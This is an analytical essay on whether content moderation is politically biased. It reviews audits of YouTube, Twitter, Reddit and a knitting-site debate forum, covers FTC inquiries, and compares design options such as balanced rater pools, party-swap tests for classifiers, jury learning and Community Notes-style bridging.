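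Matching reduced the gap between left and right from 1.85 percentage points to 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.16. In their 2020 paper, Jiang and colleagues apply the two standards to the same data and find that independence fails and separation holds. They conclude that those who allege bias against conservatives confuse a video's politics with other features that lead to removal.

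This conclusion depends on which features belong in J. Hate speech clearly belongs there, since YouTube's rules prohibit it. But J also includes whether a comment mentions public officials, American places or foreign countries. Jiang and colleagues chose these word categories because they predicted removal, and no rule forbids mentioning Texas or Mexico. If moderators were removing acceptable right-wing comments about Mexico, matching on those words could hide some of the bias.

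Matching on dislikes raises a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues do it because unpopular videos may attract more people who report comments. If left-wing users dislike right-wing videos and report the comments under them for political reasons, those reports are a source of bias, but the matching treats their effect on removal as justified.

The channel's extremeness is also debatable. Jiang and colleagues include it because extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. But they measured extremeness by how one-sidedly Democrats or Republicans shared the publisher's website, and a comment can be harmless whatever channel it appears on. They found more extreme channels on the right than on the left, so watching extreme channels more closely would affect more right-wing discussions.

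Jiang and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the fact-checkers' verdicts. They supposed that the fact-checkers were biased against conservatives and recalculated the results with more generous verdicts for right-leaning videos. Changing only "mostly true" verdicts to "true" left the left-right result the same, but changing "half true" verdicts as well made moderation appear biased against the right. Assuming an equally strong bias against liberals made moderation appear biased against the left. The problem in the worked example therefore also arises in a real dataset, though Jiang and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of such bias among the fact-checkers.

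The audit also provides little evidence about how YouTube treats left-wing and right-wing people. Jiang and colleagues classified each comment by the political leaning of the video it appeared under, so a liberal's insult to a Fox News presenter under a Fox News video would count as a right-leaning comment. They also could not tell whether YouTube's software, a YouTube employee, the person who uploaded the video or the commenter had removed a comment. The left-right result did not change when they simulated commenters deleting up to half of the missing comments themselves. But they assumed that such deletions were random, and they acknowledge that uploaders may be more likely to delete comments they disagree with.

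The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well, because the comments came from only 91 channels, and comments on the same channel share an uploader who may delete many comments or hardly any. The result also changed with how far from the centre a video had to be to count as left or right, sometimes suggesting bias against the left and sometimes against the right. The audit is good evidence that the raw gap of 79% greatly exaggerated any bias, but weaker evidence that there was no bias.

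Most researchers can't compare removed comments with those that remain. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) analyses 1,854,320 comments from left-leaning and right-leaning channels. It warns that its estimates of toxicity are probably too low because the most extreme comments had presumably disappeared before the researchers collected the data. Such missing comments could also mislead anyone judging moderation from the comments that remain. If a site removes many more toxic comments from one side, that side's remaining comments can look as mild as the other's.

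### Does one side break more rules?

The most common defence of unequal removal is that the sides behave differently. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviews eight years of research and finds little evidence that platforms remove conservative content because of its politics. Macpherson concludes that conservatives face more moderation because they break more rules. Macpherson is a policy director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge and wrote the review to prepare the group's submission to a government inquiry, so it is partly advocacy, but it draws on several independent studies.

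In the most prominent of these, published in *Nature* in October 2024, Mosleh and four colleagues studied what people posted on Twitter and whether the company later suspended their accounts. It suspended conservatives much more often, but conservatives had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. According to a summary by MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where some of the researchers worked, they concluded that unequal sanctions are not evidence of biased policies.

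The argument has the same structure as the worked example. If v is higher for one side, a platform that treats every violation alike will suspend more people from that side. A difference in suspension rates is therefore not enough to show bias.

One objection is that left-leaning experts may have decided which news sites were "low-quality". Reason, a libertarian magazine, anticipates scepticism about the word "misinformation" in its report on the study. But Mosleh and colleagues did not rely only on experts. According to Macpherson, conservatives still shared more links to low-quality sites when all-Republican groups judged the sites' quality. Rater bias against Republicans is unlikely to explain that result.

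Mosleh and Rand compared different judges in an earlier study, *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*. Users who followed public figures with poor fact-checking records shared news from lower-quality outlets, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the outlets. These users were also more likely to be conservative and used more toxic language. The associations with lower-quality news and toxic language remained after the researchers controlled for ideology.

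Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used a third kind of judge, the Community Notes system on X. Users can propose a note saying that a post is misleading, and the system relies on agreement between users with different views. Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many flagged posts as Democrats did. Renault and colleagues found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X users, but one party's users may still post more than the other's. Someone also has to propose a note before others can agree with it, so if Democrats search their opponents' posts for errors more diligently, that could produce some of the gap even if every note is fair.

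These studies answer the objection about partisan labels fairly well, but three other objections remain. The simplest is that the *Nature* study shows only that the unequal suspensions could have had a neutral cause. Twitter could have had good reason to suspend more conservatives and still have suspended some of them for their opinions.

A second objection is that the rules themselves may be unfair. A forum that bans swearing but allows condescension could enforce its rule consistently and still remove mainly one side's comments, if that side swears more. Separation can't show whether the rule is fair, because it only checks whether the rule is applied equally accurately to both sides. Judging the rule itself requires deciding how much harm swearing does and whether the forum allows equally harmful behaviour by the other side, which removal rates don't measure.

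The third objection, that these studies are about misinformation, matters most for offensive comments. The evidence that one side breaks more rules about offensive language is much weaker. Cao and colleagues found a small gap between left-leaning and right-leaning election posts on X, which would justify only a modest difference in removals even if the model that flagged the posts treated both sides alike. Mamakos and Finkel found no consistent difference between the sides on Reddit, and neither did Falkenberg and colleagues on Twitter.

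Much larger differences in the removal of offensive comments would therefore need another explanation. Rules about particular topics could be one, since right-leaning posts about immigration and abortion had far higher toxicity scores than left-leaning ones. But the classifier that produced those scores might also be biased, so an auditor would have to check them with raters from both parties, as Mosleh and colleagues did for news sites.

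### Moderators who remove their opponents

There is more direct evidence of political bias among volunteer moderators, who make most of the decisions on many sites. On Reddit, ordinary users moderate separate forums called subreddits. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) estimated the politics of Reddit commenters and moderators using a dataset of removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation.

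The study covered more than a hundred local communities and, according to Dataconomy (2024), over 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. But Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that biased removal was not limited to one side.

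This kind of bias can disappear in site-wide figures. Suppose a left-run forum removes 5% of left-wing comments and 10% of right-wing ones, while a right-run forum does the reverse, and all the comments are equally polite. If each forum receives 1,000 comments from each side, together they remove 150 of each side's 2,000 comments, or 7.5%. Independence holds for the site as a whole, although both forums discriminate. If the left-run forum is three times as large, the site removes 6.25% of left-wing comments and 8.75% of right-wing ones. A site that leans left could therefore remove a larger share of right-wing comments even if left-wing and right-wing moderators were equally biased.

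Under the separation criterion, moderators are biased only if they remove opponents' comments more often than equally hostile comments from allies. Unequal removal alone doesn't show bias, because people are often ruder when they address the other side, as Singh and colleagues found on X. For example, a conservative who visits a left-wing forum to start a fight may well deserve to have comments removed more often than its regular members do.

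Huang and colleagues also found that after having a comment removed, users posted less about politics in the same community than similar users did. Neither independence nor separation captures this effect, because both are measured only on comments that people post. If conservatives stop commenting after a few removals, a forum's later removal rates could look fair. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, biased removal made the communities more politically uniform.

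### Debating politics on a knitting site

*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues) compared moderators' decisions with users' beliefs about them. The study covered Big Issues Debate, a political group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other yarn crafters. Most users in the group were liberal, and conservatives complained that the moderators treated them unfairly.

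The group was unusually easy to audit because its moderators usually crossed out offending text and left it visible. Shen and colleagues collected 350,376 posts by 3,320 users from 2007 to 2017. Users could mark posts "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers counted a user as holding minority views if that user attracted more disagreement than agreement in most threads. In a check of 40 posts, this measure matched two people's judgments of which posts were liberal or conservative almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.916).

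To separate opinions from behaviour, the researchers used software to sort sentences by what the writer was doing, such as stating a fact, telling a personal story or challenging someone's claim. Personal judgments, emotional outbursts such as "good grief", and questioning of other people's views were more common in moderated posts. The researchers gave each post a risk score based on how strongly it showed any of these three. Counting swear words would have worked badly because the group allowed profanity.

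For posts at the same level of risk, the odds that moderators would act were 5.69 times as high for minority-view users as for others. The difference was about the same for calm posts as for risky ones. Recently sanctioned users also faced higher odds, but this effect was much smaller.

Shen and colleagues still call the bias small and its impact negligible, because Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, was only 0.13. But moderation was rare, so even a large relative difference produces a small d. If moderators act against 2 in every 1,000 majority posts, an odds ratio of 5.69 implies that they act against about 11 in every 1,000 minority posts, and d would be about 0.11, close to the reported figure. Few posts would be affected on either side, but a conservative's post would be more than five times as likely to be crossed out. Conservatives therefore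 had a stronger case for complaining of unequal treatment than Shen and colleagues' conclusion implies.

The odds ratio could overstate or understate the bias. The risk score can't capture every insult, and if conservatives were ruder in ways it missed, the bias was smaller than the ratio suggests. But Shen and colleagues chose the risky behaviours by looking at what moderators had punished. If moderators disliked a conservative style of arguing, that style would count as risky, and controlling for it would hide part of the bias.

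Most users who complained objected that other people had broken the same rules without punishment, rather than claiming that their own posts were innocent. This complaint is about separation, specifically the share of each side's violations that moderators catch.

Other users may have caused some of that imbalance. Moderators mostly judged posts that someone had reported, and liberal users outnumbered conservative ones. Suppose each side reports half of the violations it reads from its opponents and none of its own. The larger side reads all of the smaller side's posts, but the smaller side has time to read only a fifth of the larger side's. The larger side then reports half of the smaller side's violations, while the smaller side reports a tenth of the larger side's. Moderators who judged every report perfectly would still punish the smaller side's violations five times as often.

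Shen and colleagues think vague rules made matters worse. A rule like "Behave civilly" lets moderators excuse people they agree with, but it also lets users excuse themselves and feel persecuted when a moderator disagrees. Users with minority views also wrote more posts per person than those in the majority. Shen and colleagues suggest that having to defend their opinions against so many people may have made these users feel that the moderators were against them too. The group's conservatives could therefore have faced real bias and still overestimated it.

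A site can also disadvantage a minority without treating its comments differently. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a platform where moderation responds only to toxicity. In the model, stricter moderation widens the gap between how well the platform serves readers from the two political groups, even if both groups are equally toxic, because removals change which posts people see and engage with. Nobody has shown an effect this large on a real site. But if it occurs, meeting both independence and separation would not guarantee that moderation affects the two sides equally. The paper also warns that people may flag posts because they dislike the opinion, which would punish views for being unpopular.

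### The accusation before US regulators

*FTC to Investigate Big Tech's Content Moderation Practices for 'Censorship'* (Casper, 2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into alleged political bias by major platforms in February 2025. Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the agency asked the public for accounts of unfair treatment and received more than 3,000 comments. These accounts can identify cases worth investigating, but they can't establish either independence or separation, because people whose posts stayed up have little reason to write in.

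By August 2026, the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The agency was examining whether YouTube had broken its own policies when it removed content or suspended accounts, thereby deceiving people who had signed up expecting to be allowed to post that content. Ferguson said that month, without naming a company, "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." The FTC had not accused YouTube of wrongdoing, and no lawsuit had been reported by early December 2026.

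The FTC would not have to prove political bias in such a case. If YouTube removed posts that its rules allowed, it might have deceived its users even if it treated both sides the same way. A platform that openly announced a preference for one side might be biased without deceiving anyone. The FTC would need to compare removals with the published rule, so a vague rule would again leave room for dispute.

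Reason argues that discrimination against conservatives would not in itself be illegal, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial discretion. Insurance Journal notes that courts have also given platforms wide freedom to remove content under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

Some critics consider the government the greater threat to free speech. *The New Jawboning* (International Center for Law and Economics, 2026) argues that the Trump administration condemned earlier official pressure on platforms, then used the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to apply its own. The FTC also investigated Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. In 2025 a federal judge halted that investigation, calling it a "straightforward First Amendment violation" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).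 On 16 April 2026 the agency withdrew its demand for information, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

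## Designing moderation when raters divide by politics

When raters divide by party, a site has to decide what to ask them and how to combine their answers, and these choices can change what happens to a comment. Suppose eighteen people judge the remark that supporters of a carbon tax "should leave the decision to people who can budget". Five of six Democrats find it offensive, as do one of six Republicans and two of six Independents. In a pool with the political make-up of the VOICED pilot (66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents), the share who object would be:

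0.66 × 5/6 + 0.23 × 1/6 + 0.11 × 2/6 = 0.625

A site that follows the majority would remove the comment. If each group has equal weight, 8 of 18 people (44%) object, and the comment stays. The table also includes three other rules and a mirror-image comment about the tax's opponents, for which Democrats' and Republicans' reactions are reversed.

| Rule | Remark about supporters | Same remark about opponents |
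|---|---|---|
| Majority of a 66/23/11 pool | 62.5% object: remove | 33.8% object: keep |
| Majority, with equal weight for each group | 44% object: keep | 44% object: keep |
| Majority of Democrats and majority of Republicans | only Democrats object: keep | only Republicans object: keep |
| Majority of either party | Democrats object: remove | Republicans object: remove |
| Ban on slurs, insulting names and threats | contains none: keep | contains none: keep |

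Only the 66/23/11 pool treats the two comments differently. Of the other rules, one removes both comments and the rest keep both, so political balance doesn't determine how strict a site should be. Chance also affects the outcome, because few sites can afford eighteen raters per comment. If five randomly chosen raters vote, even a balanced pool removes each comment about 40% of the time.

### Rules about wording and threats

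A site can try to keep politics out of its decisions with a written rule that covers only wording and threats. This assumes that a comment's political stance is never a reason to remove it, and that whoever applies the rule can ignore that stance. Language models may fail to ignore it, because they don't always follow the rule in their instructions.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts under three rules. An appearance rule prohibited explicit, repeated or severe language but allowed mild, incidental uses. An intention rule prohibited texts whose author endorsed or encouraged harmful behaviour. A third rule prohibited only practical instructions for causing harm. The table shows results for 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Recall is the share of violations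 that the model caught.

| Model | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: recall | Intention: accuracy | Intention: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 94% | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 91% | 92% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 92% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 83% | 75% | 52% |

Under the appearance rule, the models caught most violations but also flagged many comments whose language was only mild, joking or quoted. Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 and Gemini missed at least two-thirds of the violations. Their accuracy was still above 90% because few comments broke that rule.

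The models also tended to give the same verdict when the rule changed. For example, Llama flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both the intention rule and the instructions rule, although the question expresses violent intent without containing any instructions. When the two rules required different verdicts on a Civil Comments text, the models got both right only 25% to 31% of the time.

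These figures depend on how Zhang and colleagues decided which verdicts were correct. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text on six features, such as offensive vocabulary and the author's approval of harm, and used fixed formulas to turn the scores into verdicts. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the formulas' verdicts 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. But any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time on appearance and intention. Some of the apparent over-flagging may therefore be reasonable disagreement about how much mild language the rule allows.

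The study did not sort comments by political side, so it doesn't show whether the errors would hurt one side more. Newer models may follow rules better, and a site can test its own model by giving it the same comments under two different rules and seeing whether the verdicts change when they should.

Adding definitions to a moderation rule may not help much. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the insulted groups use about themselves. Explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the rule it describes.

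Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would miss contempt expressed politely. Rossini's example, that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, contains no slur, insult or threat. In the meme dataset by Herrmann and colleagues, removing every uncivil meme and nothing else would miss about one in six intolerant memes and take down many that were rude but not intolerant.

A site could ban specific content, such as calls to take away a group's right to vote. This would cover Rossini's example, but the site would be prohibiting a political position. It would have to defend that choice openly instead of claiming that its rules concern only wording.

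A rule about wording can also change which subjects people discuss. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) argues that removing toxic comments distorts the content of a discussion unless toxicity is entirely unrelated to content, which is very unlikely. If people swear more about immigration than about taxes, a ban on swearing removes a larger share of the comments about immigration, even if moderators apply it perfectly.

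### Swapping the parties' names

A party-swap test checks whether software gives a comment the same score after someone exchanges the parties' names. The auditor writes pairs such as "Democrats are idiots" and "Republicans are idiots", then calculates:

partisan gap = average of (score for the attack on Democrats − score for the same attack on Republicans)

A positive gap means the software rates attacks on Democrats as worse. If the two sentences score 0.74 and 0.66 and the site removes everything above 0.70, it deletes the insult aimed at Democrats and keeps the otherwise identical one.

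Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used swaps of this kind to study terms for identity groups. One toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Garg and colleagues averaged the size of such differences and ignored their direction. A test using party names needs the direction too, because a classifier that scores attacks on Democrats 0.2 higher in half the pairs and 0.2 lower in the other half is erratic but doesn't favour either party overall.

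Garg and colleagues also tried to remove the differences by adding a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the outputs for a comment and its swapped version

A larger λ penalises unequal outputs more heavily. With λ at 5, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and the classifier still told toxic comments from harmless ones about as well overall. But for identity terms left out of this training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A site that trained its classifier to treat "Democrats" and "Republicans" equally would probably have to do the same for "libs", "MAGA" and each new nickname.

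The test assumes that changing the name leaves the offence unchanged, which isn't always true. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Forcing equal scores on them can leave the more vulnerable group with less protection. The classifier with λ at 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterpart. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, but none of those had an asymmetric counterpart.

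Political comments that differ only in the group they name may not be equivalent. "The Democrats are communists" is a familiar attack, while the same claim about Republicans sounds like a joke. Swapping the names can also make a true accusation false. "Send the Muslims home" differs from "Send the Republicans home" because it demands that people leave the country because of their religion, a trait many hate-speech policies protect. It is reasonable to require equal scores for generic insults to two parties that the site's rules treat alike.

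Software can pass a swap test and still treat the two sides' real comments unequally. If one side's insults rely on slang that a classifier doesn't recognise, the classifier could score every swapped pair equally but miss more of that side's violations, and so fail separation. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, the penalty reduced the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments correctly passed from 0.084 to 0.041, but it increased the difference in the share of toxic comments caught from 0.082 to 0.112.

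Swapping party names also can't show whether software reacts to a position that attacks nobody. To test that, an auditor would need separate pairs of comments, such as "I support the carbon tax because it will cut pollution" and "I oppose the carbon tax because it will raise heating bills". Neither should score near the removal threshold.

### Choosing who judges

A site that relies on raters can give equal weight to raters from each party. This assumes that partisan reactions are legitimate but that neither side's should dominate. There is good evidence that the mix of raters can affect whom moderation protects, though it concerns groups other than political parties.

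In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee used 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to simulate teams of 20 moderators. The teams had different shares of women, racial groups, and lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) people. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then calculated how much the average toxicity of the comments fell, using each group's own ratings. They repeated this 2,000 times for each team make-up.

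As the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity, as rated by women, fell from 22.5% to 12%. Proportional representation did not always protect groups equally. LGB people got a smaller reduction than others until they made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. When decisions required three votes out of five, this threshold rose to about 70%, because a minority's votes have little effect unless it can form a majority.

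Part of this effect may come from the method. Each comment had only about five raters, so a group's toxicity rating sometimes came from a single person. If the simulation chose that person as the moderator, their rating determined both whether the comment was removed and how much the group was measured to benefit. This overlap has less effect in the simulations with several votes, but a statistical model filled in most of those votes.

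Chen and Lee controlled for politics but did not vary the political make-up of the teams, so their simulations offer only an analogy for party balance. A team dominated by Democrats might protect Democrats better, just as a team dominated by women protected women better, but the effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of gender.

Their regression results show that adding liberals to a pool of raters need not increase removal. With other traits held constant, the odds that a liberal wanted a given comment removed were about 25% lower than a conservative's. Conservatives also rated the comments as more toxic, and the difference in removal disappeared once the model accounted for this. But in the surveys by Solomon and colleagues and by Pradel and colleagues, Democrats wanted more removal than Republicans did. Those surveys tested attacks on particular groups, while this dataset contains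 a broader mix of comments, in which profanity may matter more.

A site that reserves equal places for each party also has to decide how to handle raters who belong to neither. In the carbon-tax example, the two parties cancel out, so the Independents decide the outcome. If four of them had objected instead of two, 10 of 18 people would have found the comment offensive and the site would have removed it. Matching the pool to the country's population or to the site's own users would produce other results. If a site's users lean left, a pool matched to them would also lean left.

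### Keeping the disagreement

Majority voting discards the minority's view, so another option is to keep it in the training data. The simplest way is a soft label, which stores the share of raters who object. The carbon-tax comment would get 0.44 instead of "not offensive". This assumes that the amount of disagreement is what matters, but the source of the disagreement can matter too:

| Comment | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Soft label |
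|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the parties | 5 of 6 object | 1 of 6 objects | 2 of 6 object | 0.44 |
| Divides people within each party | 3 of 6 object | 3 of 6 object | 2 of 6 object | 0.44 |

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system that learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment. The site's operator chooses the make-up of a jury, for example four liberals, four conservatives and four independents. The system draws many juries with that make-up from its raters, predicts each juror's score and combines the results. The operator can also ask what change to the jury would reverse a verdict.

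Sixteen moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord designed juries of twelve for the experiment. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest. The system's predictions for the chosen jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

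Party balance probably explains little of the 13.6% reversal rate. The moderators chose far more non-White and non-binary jurors than the original data contained, but the shares of liberals and conservatives on their juries did not differ significantly from those in the original data. The experiment also counted "slightly toxic" as toxic, so some of the reversals may concern comments that few people would remove. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could choose a biased jury, and they recommend publishing the jury's make-up.

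Predicting each party's verdict also assumes that a person's party is reliable evidence of how they judge comments. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement between raters and finds mixed evidence that demographic information about raters improves predictions. A model trained on few raters from a group may reproduce a stereotype of that group. The review also cites research in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. In VOICED, party explained very little of the disagreement about a typical comment, so a predicted "Republican verdict" would often hide nearly as much disagreement as the overall vote.

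According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful models use partial pooling, which lets estimates for different people or groups borrow information from each other. In a simple version, each party's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and everyone's:

estimate = (n × party's share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters from the party, and k controls how strongly the estimate moves towards the overall share. With n and k both 6, the estimate for Democrats falls from 83% to 64%, and the estimate for Republicans rises from 17% to 31%. This correction is sensible when only six people represent each party. As more people from a party rate the comment, their answers count for more.

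Asking a language model to play a Democrat and a Republican is cheaper than asking real people, but riskier. The persona experiments by Civelli and colleagues suggest that a site could mistake the model's behaviour for a division among its users.

Sites can also send disputed comments to human reviewers, but only if the software can tell which comments people would dispute. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with human raters on four datasets. The models were less certain about texts on which people disagreed more, which supports using uncertainty to choose comments for review. But when models gave ratings that no human had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A site that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers would probably miss some of these errors. All four models were small, with at most 8 billion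 parameters, so these results may not apply to the leading models.

A safer system would also send reviewers every comment on which it predicts the parties would disagree, however confident the model is, and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers have political views too, so each disputed comment would need at least one reviewer from each side, and a rule for when they disagree.

### Removing only what both sides object to

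A site could remove a comment only when most Democrats and most Republicans object to it. This rule assumes that a comment bad enough to remove will offend even people who share its politics. That is plausible for the worst comments, since people of different political views in the experiment by Munzert and colleagues largely agreed about which posts were most hateful. The rule would also prevent a larger group from removing opinions merely because they are unpopular, a danger that *Spiral of Silence* identifies in systems that rely on users' flags.

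The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X. It originally displayed notes that a large enough share of the users who rated them found helpful. On 28 February 2022 it switched to a method called bridging, which favours notes that people with different views both find helpful. The method estimates each rater's position from past ratings, without asking about party, and models a rating roughly as:

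rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If raters with positive positions like a note and raters with negative positions dislike it, the model can fit those ratings by giving the note a positive position, and its helpfulness stays low. Helpfulness is high only if people on both sides rate the note well, and the system displays notes whose helpfulness reaches 0.40. A moderation system could apply the same formula to ratings of offensiveness, with "severity" in place of helpfulness. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes other ways to measure the distance between users, such as comparing which political news sources they follow.

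Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps. A measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.320 to 0.390. The pattern was similar among people who contributed in both periods, so new members alone don't explain it. But the platform also changed in other ways at the same time, and Bertani and colleagues acknowledge they can't establish that bridging was the cause.

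The evidence that the notes improved after the switch was weak. Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of notes an average score of 15.5 before the switch and 28.8 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bridging also gave fewer notes a definite verdict than majority voting. Only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, and on average it appears 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, so a moderation system this slow would leave most abuse visible while people were reading it.

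Notes and removals also have different purposes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that a correction needs approval from both groups because a correction that only one group supports is unlikely to persuade the other. Removing a threat doesn't have to persuade anyone. When raters fail to agree, a missing note leaves readers without some context, while abuse that stays up remains visible to its target.

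The most serious objection to requiring both sides to agree before removing a comment is that abuse only one side recognises stays up. The people a dogwhistle targets may recognise it when nobody else does. Politely worded prejudice, which divided liberals and conservatives in the first study by Sap and colleagues, would also stay up if most conservatives found it acceptable, however many liberals objected. Partisans could exploit the rule by calling every attack on their opponents acceptable.

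Requiring two majorities also makes removal less likely when the parties agree. Suppose 70% of people in each party object to a comment. Fourteen raters deciding by simple majority would remove it about 91% of the time. If removal instead required a majority of the seven raters from each party, the chance would fall to about 76%. A site could compensate by using more raters, which would cost more, or by lowering the threshold for each party, which would weaken the protection against partisan removal.

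One way to limit these failures is to require cross-side agreement only for comments that are rude about a party or its policies. Threats and attacks on groups protected by the site's policy would come down under a written rule, whether or not raters from both parties objected. The carbon-tax remark and its mirror image would both stay up. Raters from different parties could still disagree about whether a coded remark attacks a protected group.
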